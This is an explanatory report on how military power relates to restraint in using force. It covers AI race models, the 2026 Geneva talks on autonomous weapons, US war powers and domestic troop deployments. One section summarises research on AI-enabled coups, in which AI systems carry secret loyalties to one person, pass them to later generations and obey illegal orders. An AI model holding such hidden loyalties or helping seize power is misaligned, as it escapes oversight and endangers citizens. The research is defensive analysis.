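A different literature covers how careful a competitor will be when it is ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

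A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's project succeeds, the first team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams, so the teams don't care who wins when $e = 0$, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best one leads the second best by $\Delta$. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the follower must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so its expected payoff from winning is about $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $s(1 - e)$, because the leader succeeds with probability $s$. The follower is indifferent when

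$$s - \Delta = s(1 - e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader takes every precaution if its lead is larger than $e$ and none if its lead is zero.

| Lead ($\Delta$) | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
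| 0.5 | 50% | none |

In this model, a large lead produces restraint, but enmity offsets that effect, so halving enmity increases restraint as much as doubling the lead.

More teams make things worse when capabilities are public, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also add to the danger. If neither of the two teams knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, since neither can discover that its rival is right behind it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

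### When the follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing AI teams, the leader always wins, so the follower never deploys anything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, two states gradually learn how a new weapon works, and in each period either state can wait or deploy an immature version. More powerful versions are more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

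A simplified version of the follower's choice shows what drives it. Let a disaster cost 1 and losing the race cost $e$, and suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability $p$, causes a disaster with probability $d$, and otherwise loses anyway. It does better by deploying if

$$d + (1 - p - d)\,e < e, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad e > \frac{d}{p + d}$$

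With a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 20 percent chance of winning, the follower takes the risk if losing is more than a third as bad as the disaster. If its chance of winning is only 2 percent, it takes the risk only if losing is more than 83 percent as bad. A follower that is far behind therefore usually gives up, while a capable one that hates its rival takes the risk. In the full model, such a follower becomes more careful if it catches up, because it then understands the weapon better and can get the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

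*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that points the same way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress but built up a risk that only the person choosing it bore. Unsafe choices came partly from fear of falling behind and from the opponent's actions, not only from a taste for risk. People playing for experimental payoffs are in a very different position from a defense ministry, but the experiment shows the effect outside the mathematical models.

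### Do the results carry over to approving force?

If these models are applied to approving force, the approval chain is the safety precaution. The leading state can then keep several approvers, while the state behind it has to decide whether to remove its own.

The biggest problem is that in both models a disaster also harms the state that causes it, which is the leader's only reason for taking precautions. If the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' model still got its full payoff after a disaster, it would have no reason to take precautions, however large its lead. A mistaken air strike is much closer to that case. The school strike in Minab killed Iranian children, and the people who approved it bore none of that harm. The models are a better guide to nuclear command, where an accidental war would destroy both sides, and to friendly fire.

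War also differs from a race because the enemy is already fighting, whether or not the stronger side slows down. Iran did not decide how hard to fight based on how much legal review the United States gave each target. In a battle, the stronger side's rate of fire relative to the enemy's limits how long it can delay, as in Lanchester's equations. The race models apply better to the earlier decision about whether to build and field weapons that can fire without approval, since each side watches what the other is building.

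For those decisions, the follower's gamble helps explain a pattern that relative power alone doesn't. Pakistan and Cold War NATO both planned to let field officers use nuclear weapons early, and both were strong enough for the gamble to have a chance of working. Ireland and Austria could never match a great power militarily and aren't in such a race, so their parliaments can keep a veto over missions abroad. The pressure to drop approvals would then be greatest in the middle of the power range, among near-peers and states slightly behind them.

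In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rivals who would each like to stop a dangerous race, but only if the other stops too. They wrote about firms but note that the model may also fit states. If each rival sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the risk gets out of hand. If the news takes too long to arrive, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, and if each also doubts that the other is rational enough to stop, it may be the only one. States that show restraint by keeping human approval over force face this problem, because a satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether a drone's software waits for a person to press a button.

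Stafford and colleagues also found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because more states then use it. Suppose an army launches 100 drone strikes with a person approving each one, and two hit the wrong target. Without approval, 10 percent would hit the wrong target, so commanders refuse to remove the person. Engineers then cut that rate to 4 percent. Commanders accept it, stop requiring approval, and order 200 strikes because they no longer have to wait. Eight hit the wrong target, four times as many as before, even though the error rate without approval has fallen by more than half.

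### Giving up germ weapons in 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would limit its research to defense. He extended the policy to toxins the following February, and the military destroyed its stocks. No treaty required this, and the international convention banning such weapons did not open for signature until 1972.

The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to disable anybody, drift with the wind, and may infect the side that releases them. Nuclear weapons already gave the United States a faster and more certain threat. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled Nixon saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued to the government that biological weapons were a cheap way for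 poor countries to threaten rich ones, so the United States, with the most expensive arsenal in the world, had good reason to discourage them.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States came to suspect this but did not restart its own program, because it had enough military slack to deter an attack without biological weapons.

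A large lead was not necessary, though. Britain abandoned its own offensive program in the 1950s, when it had far fewer nuclear weapons than either superpower. Having another weapon that did the same job seems to have mattered more than having the most weapons. Nixon also excluded from his announcement tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam at the time.

### Refusing the landmine ban

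In 1997 the United States had a greater lead over its rivals than in 1969, since the Soviet Union no longer existed. That September, governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The American delegation asked for exceptions for Korea and for some mines that protect anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers. The other governments refused. President Bill Clinton then announced that the United States would not sign the treaty, though nearly all of its NATO allies did.

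The Korean exception makes some sense in terms of local margin. North Korea had about a million soldiers, a threat Belgium did not face, and Seoul is roughly 50 kilometers from the border, so minefields would give reinforcements time to arrive from overseas. But American power put the United States in Korea in the first place. A state that defends allies around the world will nearly always have one front where it is locally weak, and it tends to write its rules for that front. Its allies can give up landmines partly because the United States defends them.

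The United States restrained itself more than its law required. In the thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, it reportedly used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Its policy kept changing, however. Barack Obama barred the mines outside Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. The United States apparently valued keeping the weapon available more than using it. A promise to other governments would have been much harder to reverse than a president's policy. Ikenberry thinks such promises are valuable for that reason, and it is probably also why the United States declined to make one.

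### Geneva, November 2026

Autonomous weapons have followed the pattern of landmines so far. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that limits weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including one to require human vetoes.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October,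 50 states including France, Germany and Italy had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. Bot Mutiny's summary lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of a timetable for binding rules, and says the American government preferred each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law.

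Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they haven't agreed on. The American and Russian delegations gradually cut back the draft, and one version presented the new rules mainly as clarifications of existing law. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

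At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument's rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

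The accounts agree that Russia was the most stubborn. Løvold thinks the United States also got what it wanted, a process it can still stop later. It is hard to know whether the Americans would have blocked the word "negotiate" alone, because they never had to.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, recommended this route even if China, Russia and the United States stayed out. They argued that without agreed rules, states set the standard through the weapons they build and use. Air defense systems have already made a brief, poorly informed human check seem normal. A treaty could counter this, but most of its early members would be states unlikely to build such weapons.

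### Washington's order to hurry and the Senate's rules

The US president's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, directs the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which would write some of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and switch to manual control, and to record how they chose their targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that they work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The military would also have to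 record failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

These rules would slow the military down very little. An operator who can supervise and intervene is "on the loop," which means the weapon can act without anyone's approval. The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and gives no one outside the chain of command the right to stop an attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The nuclear ban is firm, but no American official has proposed doing what it forbids.

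Democrats wrote most of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senators of both parties agreed to some limits despite concern about China. That concern may have influenced which limits they chose, since they avoided those that would cause delays. As of December 3, Congress had not finished the bill and was still considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun.

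### Do stronger states support fewer limits?

Political scientists don't seem to have tested statistically whether military power predicts a state's position on autonomous weapons, but a rough comparison is possible. The three countries that spend the most on their militaries are the United States, China and Russia. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules in Geneva, and Bode and colleagues call China's support for a ban "qualified". None of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty has nuclear weapons, and one of them, Panama, has no army.

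Power explains the positions of states in the middle of the list much less well. France and Germany are among the world's largest military spenders and signed the October call for a strict mandate, while Britain, a similar power, did not. Israel is a small country and opposes binding rules, but either its hostile neighbors or its large industry making such weapons could explain that, whatever its overall strength. The states outside the landmine treaty are similarly mixed and include the United States, Russia and China, but also Pakistan and both Koreas. Support for limits seems to come mostly from states that have neither a global military role nor a hostile neighbor.

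The United States has the same reason to favor a ban on autonomous weapons as it had to give up biological weapons. Cheap pilotless drones help weaker armies destroy expensive ships and tanks, and the United States owns more of those than any other country. But nuclear weapons can't replace drones in the Taiwan Strait, and inspectors can't easily check that a rival has kept a person in control. Many American officials also expect to win a race in AI, so they think a limit would give up a lead rather than protect one.

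Whether a state with a large military lead supports restraint depends on who is in office. The United States voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, under a new president and with much the same military lead, it voted against the next one, alongside Russia and North Korea.

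## Are the states that can afford vetoes also best placed to concentrate power at home?

A large military lead gives a government time to let others veto a use of force. It may also make it easier for a leader to use that force against his own citizens. If so, the states best able to accept a distributed veto are also those whose leaders have the most to gain from avoiding one. Several older theorists argued the opposite, that foreign danger makes governments despotic and safety lets them stay free.

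### Spare troops and equipment

A military with more troops than it needs abroad can send soldiers into its own cities without weakening its position overseas much. The Intercept (2025) put the number of troops deployed inside the United States at about 35,000 by September 2025, although the Pentagon would not give a total. That is under 2 percent of the roughly two million people in the active forces, the National Guard and the reserves. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers along the whole front, could not spare the same share as easily.

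Governments can also use military equipment at home. In 2020 the US border agency flew a Predator, a drone originally built for the military, over protests in Minneapolis. Software that merges video and old reports to find a missile launcher could also help a government track protest organizers.

Seizing a country takes far less than a great power's arsenal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army out, and almost every state has a few battalions. A very large military may be harder to capture, because more commanders could resist. Military size alone therefore probably doesn't put a dominant state's citizens in much more danger than citizens elsewhere.

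### Wars that voters hardly feel

The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He then has 60 days to end the fighting unless Congress authorizes it. The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *Methodology* cites the legal scholar David Golove's explanation that the founders gave Congress a say over war because they expected ordinary people to resist wars that brought them suffering and taxes.

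Rich democracies have reduced how much most voters must fight in and pay for wars. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that an average voter weighs a war's burden on her against its possible gains. If the military relies on machines instead of soldiers, and wealthier taxpayers pay for most of the machines, she has little reason to object to a small war against a weak enemy. Sarah Kreps writes in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that the United States used to pay for wars partly with special taxes, which reminded voters of the cost, but borrowed the money for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Matthew Waxman argued in 2016 that drones, special forces and cyberattacks draw less attention from Congress and the public, and that President Obama had used them to extend what presidents can do alone.

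Libya in 2011 shows how low risk can also weaken a legal limit. When the American air campaign passed 60 days without authorization, the administration argued that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities", partly because Libyan forces had little ability to return fire. The Reporting Project describes the executive branch as holding a similar position, that hostilities occur only when the two sides exchange fire. A weak state's president could seldom use this argument, because the enemy would be firing at his troops.

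The executive branch's own test for when a president may act without Congress has the same effect. He may do so if he could reasonably see a national interest in using force and anticipates an operation of limited nature, scope and duration. Todd Buchwald, a former senior State Department official, called the test "remarkably elastic and easily satisfied." A president whose military is much stronger than the opponent's can nearly always anticipate a short war.

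### Pressure from outside

In June 1987, as huge crowds in South Korea demanded democracy, President Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power by force, prepared to send in the army. Ronald Reagan wrote to urge restraint, and the American ambassador warned Chun that using troops would damage the alliance. Chun held back and soon accepted direct elections. He had other reasons, including the Seoul Olympics a year later, but South Korea relied on American soldiers to deter North Korea, so he had to take the warning seriously. No foreign government has comparable leverage over an American president or Xi Jinping.

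Outside pressure is inconsistent, though. In 1980 Chun's troops killed about 200 people, and perhaps many more, in the South Korean city of Gwangju, and Washington kept supporting him. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Western governments stopped selling arms to China, which was far weaker then than it is now, but the Communist Party stayed in power. The leader of a dominant state is free of outside pressure, but leaders of weaker states have often escaped it too.

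### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and police who will do what he wants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI that outperforms the top human experts could end this dependence. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next, eventually including systems that run military equipment. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack the army's robots or design new weapons.

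One of their scenarios begins without a coup plot. Tension with a rival is rising, officials are buying robots to replace soldiers, and everyone is in a hurry. The president insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. As a result, the robots would in some situations carry out illegal orders, including ones that could help a coup.

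How much protection people would lose if robots replaced soldiers depends on how often soldiers refuse orders now. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that some commanders refused orders and that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into the city. His superiors replaced him, a military court jailed him, and the army went in under other commanders. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but using robots trained to obey one person would remove it entirely.

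Forethought's 2025 report recommends that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, give them rules against assisting a coup, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power. The later article suggests limiting how much autonomous force one human can command, requiring several parties to authorize its use, and geofencing weapons so that they work only within a set area.

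The article acknowledges that some of these rules would slow the adoption of military AI, and treats this as a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. As in the race models, a state far ahead of its rivals has more room for such rules, and the robot scenario goes wrong largely because pressure from a rival makes officials hurry. But the leading state is also likely to have the dangerous systems first. The 2025 report says that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI, currently the United States, might let the coup's leaders control the rest of the world, because very rapid AI progress could leave nobody strong enough to resist.

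### Danger abroad and power at home

In his 1906 essay on military organization, Otto Hintze compared England with the land powers of continental Europe. Prussia had strong neighbors on open borders, so its rulers raised a large standing army, along with the taxes and officials needed to support it, and weakened the old assemblies in the process. England had the sea and a navy to defend it. A navy can attack foreign ports but is nearly useless against a crowd in London, so Parliament had less to fear from it than from a large army.

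Poland, another land power, instead kept a veto that let any single member of its parliament end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria took all of its territory. The Polish veto applied to laws and taxes rather than to the use of force, and Poland had other weaknesses. Still, its fate suggests that Hintze's pattern, in which dangerous borders go with strong rulers, may exist partly because some threatened states that kept their vetoes were destroyed.

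Harold Lasswell extended the idea to modern war in *The Garrison State* (1941). He feared that lasting danger, especially from bombing that exposed civilians as well as soldiers, would make "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in every society. Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that republics must limit both violence between states and domination by their own rulers. A republic under constant threat must build a state that can dominate it. By uniting, the American states did not have to arm against one another, so each could stay free with few soldiers.

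The United States fits these arguments until about 1940, when it had the world's largest economy, weak neighbors and an army of under 200,000. The Second World War and the Cold War then gave it a huge permanent military, most of which it kept after the Soviet Union collapsed. Presidents also began to fight without Congress while the country faced real danger. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, and later presidents cited Korea when they faced far weaker enemies. Presidents gained these powers because of danger, and a large lead over other states makes the powers easier to keep. But Lasswell's full prediction failed, because the United States held competitive elections throughout the Cold War.

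Michael Desch found in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that civilians control their military best when the country faces a serious foreign threat and little trouble at home, because officers then concentrate on the enemy. Control is weakest when the country faces serious trouble at home and little foreign threat. His theory gives no clear prediction when neither threat is serious, and he judged that American civilian control had weakened after the Cold War. In 1993, for instance, senior officers publicly resisted President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, and he settled for a compromise.

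Officers who resist a president limit his power, so weaker civilian control might protect citizens against a would-be autocrat. It might also let generals get their way on questions that voters should decide. Such resistance isn't a distributed veto, because officers have no recognized right to refuse a lawful order.

### Twenty-one votes on Iran

Presidents sent Congress more than 120 of the 48-hour reports between 1973 and July 2025, according to the Reporting Project. Congress passed only a handful of authorizations for war in that time. Presidents can also avoid the 60-day limit by reporting related attacks as separate events, each of which ends before the deadline. The executive branch holds that the law doesn't cover covert operations.

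The 2026 war with Iran was much larger than most of these operations. It began on February 28, so the 60 days ran out around May 1. According to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026), President Trump told Congress that day that the deadline didn't apply because hostilities had "terminated," but he also made clear that the war might be far from over. A ceasefire had begun on April 7, so by the government's count the fighting had ended well within the limit.

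On June 23 the Senate voted 50–48 to direct the president to withdraw American forces from the hostilities with Iran, after the House had done the same. The two chambers had never before both passed such a resolution under the 1973 law (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The resolution had little effect because resolutions of this kind don't go to the president for signature, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a measure must do so to have legal force. A White House official also pointed out that the vote succeeded only because two Republicans were absent.

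Trump notified Congress in July that military action had resumed, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. The House passed another resolution that month, but the Senate rejected a similar one, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Senate refused again by 49–50 in September, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, and by 48–51 on November 19. Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026), citing The New York Times, counts 21 votes in Congress on the war. By the November vote, the second round of fighting had lasted about twice the 60 days.

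This war only partly fits the argument that the public will accept a war in which few of its own soldiers die. American losses were low, at 23 dead by the 270th day according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026), but this did not win voters over. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released in June, only one in four Americans thought the war had been worth its costs. Oil prices surged, and Xinhua describes the war as one widely accepted cause of the Republicans' heavy losses in the November elections. The war continued despite the public's opposition.

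Part of the reason is that a German government can't begin a mission without a majority in the Bundestag, while an American president can continue a war until Congress passes a law against it, and he can veto that law. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators are enough to uphold it. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the comfortable Democratic majorities that take office in January will fall well short of two thirds.

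Congress could instead refuse to fund the war, which a majority in one chamber can do. But here strength does weaken a domestic check. Trump said in late November that the war was already funded through January. A military this rich has enough weapons and appropriated money for many months of limited war, while a poorer government would have to return to its legislature much sooner.

Courts have not filled the gap so far. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional. American judges have usually declined to decide such cases, often because the plaintiffs could not show the kind of personal injury a court requires to hear a case.

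### Troops in American cities

American governors normally command their states' National Guard, part-time soldiers who respond to disasters and unrest. Voss and Hickey explain in *Tracking Domestic Deployments of the U.S. Military* that the president can pay for Guard missions under a governor's command only if the governor agrees. He can also "federalize" the troops, taking command of them himself without the governor's consent. The president can't dismiss governors, so their consent works as a distributed veto, but the tracker shows the federal government increasingly bypassing it in 2025.

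In June 2025 Trump federalized 4,000 members of the California National Guard after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. The law he used allows this in an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president can't enforce the law with "the regular forces." The troops deployed on June 8, the state sued on June 9, and on June 12 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that none of these conditions applied. A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court allowed the deployment to continue during the appeal.

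Six months after the first ruling, about 300 of the troops were still under federal command, though Los Angeles had long been calm. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) reports that the administration had sent some of them to Oregon after a judge there blocked the use of Oregon's own Guard. The appeals court ruled against the original order on October 23, 2026, more than 16 months after Trump issued it and long after the deployment had ended. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, thinks the decision matters mainly for later cases, because the judges held that courts can review such orders and owe the president only limited deference. The California governor's office (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, says the judges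 found that his claim of a rebellion was not even a "colorable assessment."

The courts acted faster in Chicago, where a judge blocked the deployment in October 2025, within days of the troops' arrival in Illinois. In December, the U.S. Supreme Court left the block in place in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). The government had claimed that delay caused harm, telling the justices that crowds had threatened and assaulted federal officers at an immigration building. The troops still waited more than two months, and the federal government didn't lose control of Chicago.

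In Washington, the president commands the National Guard himself, and troops who arrived in August 2025 were still there 14 months later. At a hearing in October 2026, the appeals judges began by asking the government whether a president's power to deploy them had any limits, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). According to Just Security, the Supreme Court left open whether a president could invoke the Insurrection Act, an old law on using troops against unrest, or claim an inherent constitutional power to deploy them, though the Court's reasoning makes both routes harder.

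Relative power can't explain why the same president met much stronger resistance to the Chicago deployment than to the bombing of Iran, because the US military lead was the same in both cases. Illinois could show a judge that the deployment harmed it and get an answer in days. No state or citizen had an equally easy way to challenge the bombing.

### China's missing generals

China also has slack, at least outside the Taiwan Strait, and Xi Jinping has used some of it to tighten his control. In 2022 the Communist Party appointed seven men, including Xi, to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, including a vice chairman of the commission and the commander of the forces facing Taiwan. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of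 the joint staff. By the end of the month only Xi and one general remained on the commission.

The official reasons included corruption, and the military's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the system that gives Xi, the commission's chairman, the final say. Zhang was one of the few senior Chinese officers who had seen combat. Removing so many commanders probably makes the military worse for a time, since replacements need to learn the job and frightened officers avoid decisions. But the damage doesn't seem to have been crippling. In late December 2025, about ten weeks after the commander of the forces facing Taiwan was expelled, China held large exercises around the island. That month the Pentagon judged that the purges probably disrupted the force in the short term but could leave it more capable later.

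The dismissed generals never had a veto, but when the Central Military Commission had seven members, they could at least tell Xi that a plan was bad. Control of force at home has also narrowed. Until 2018, China's cabinet shared authority over the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that handles unrest. That force now answers only to the commission.

Military pressure can lead a dictator to loosen his control of the army. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam Hussein first chose Iraqi officers for their loyalty and restricted their training and communications to prevent coups. When the war with Iran went badly in the mid-1980s, he gave his commanders more freedom and let them train properly, and Iraq fought much better in 1988. A dictator with a large lead in military power can weaken his army to keep control of it at less risk of defeat. The same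 lead that makes it safer for a state to give several people a veto over force therefore also makes it safer for a dictator to purge his officers.

### Does force at home face a deadline?

In most domestic uses of force, the government decides when to act and faces people with few weapons or none, so it has more time to decide than it would with a missile 75 seconds from impact. In Lanchester's square law, the stronger side loses people while it waits because the enemy keeps shooting. If the other side isn't shooting, the government loses no one, however slowly it decides. This should be as true for a weak state as for a strong one, because the size of a foreign rival's army doesn't affect the calculation.

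When the United States was young and weak, a judge could veto the use of militia against a rebellion. Protect Democracy's *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (2026), a report by an advocacy group that opposes using troops as police, discusses the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a tax. Under a 1792 law, President Washington could call out state militias against a rebellion only after a federal judge certified that it was too strong for the ordinary courts. A Supreme Court justice did so in August, and the militia marched in the autumn. The delay did no serious harm, even though Britain still held forts on American soil. Congress dropped the judge's role in 1795, so the United States now lacks this check despite being much stronger.

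South Korea provided a quicker example in 2024, when President Yoon declared martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past police and, about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, voted 190–0 to demand that he lift it. North Korea, whose border is close to Seoul, did not attack during those hours.

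### Insurgents, infiltrators and drones that serve both purposes

Some domestic enemies use armed force. In June 2014 Islamic State fighters took Mosul from a much larger Iraqi garrison within a week. A government in that position has little more time than one facing a foreign invasion. Germany's constitution offers a reasonable solution. The government may use soldiers against organized, armed insurgents when the police can't cope, but it must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. Troops can respond at once and parliament can veto their use later, but this works badly if the force used on the first day is enough to arrest the parliament.

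Infiltration is harder to deal with, because a foreign attack can look like a domestic one. In February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea. For weeks Russia denied they were its troops, and it annexed the territory in March. A Ukrainian rule requiring a judge's approval before using troops against citizens would have given Russia more time. Foreign governments can also corrupt the people who hold a veto. Poland's neighbors bribed members of its parliament to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. Weak states next to strong ones are the most exposed to both tactics.

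Leaders can exploit the same confusion. Yoon said he was protecting the country from pro-North Korean forces, and Trump claimed a danger of rebellion in Los Angeles. If a leader can escape a domestic veto by calling his opponents foreign agents, someone else has to decide whether the label is true, a job the 1792 law gave to a judge.

Weak states have the most difficulty putting human vetoes on weapons that can be used both against invaders and against their own citizens. Geofencing could stop American autonomous drones from firing inside the United States unless a judge and a congressional leader had also agreed. This would barely hinder the military, since it expects to fight its wars overseas. Ukraine is fighting on its own territory, so the same restriction would disable its drones where it needs them. It could exempt the front line, but the exempt area would have to change as the front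 moved, and whoever controlled the map could also exempt Kyiv. A weak state can usually wait for approval before sending troops against a crowd, but building that veto into its weapons is much harder if it expects to be invaded.

The table shows states in every combination of foreign danger and domestic restraint. External margin is the slack a state has against its foreign opponents, and checks are limits on using force at home. Two of the placements are debatable. China has a large margin for its survival but almost none in a war over Taiwan. The United States has strong checks in Chicago but weaker ones in Washington. The two Koreas threaten each other across the same border and have opposite systems, so danger alone does not determine whether anyone can refuse to use force.

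| | Strong checks at home | Weak checks at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Large external margin** | United States: judges kept troops off Chicago's streets | China: Xi heads the commission that commands the army and the paramilitary police |
| **Small external margin** | South Korea: the National Assembly ended martial law within hours | North Korea: one leader commands every armed force |
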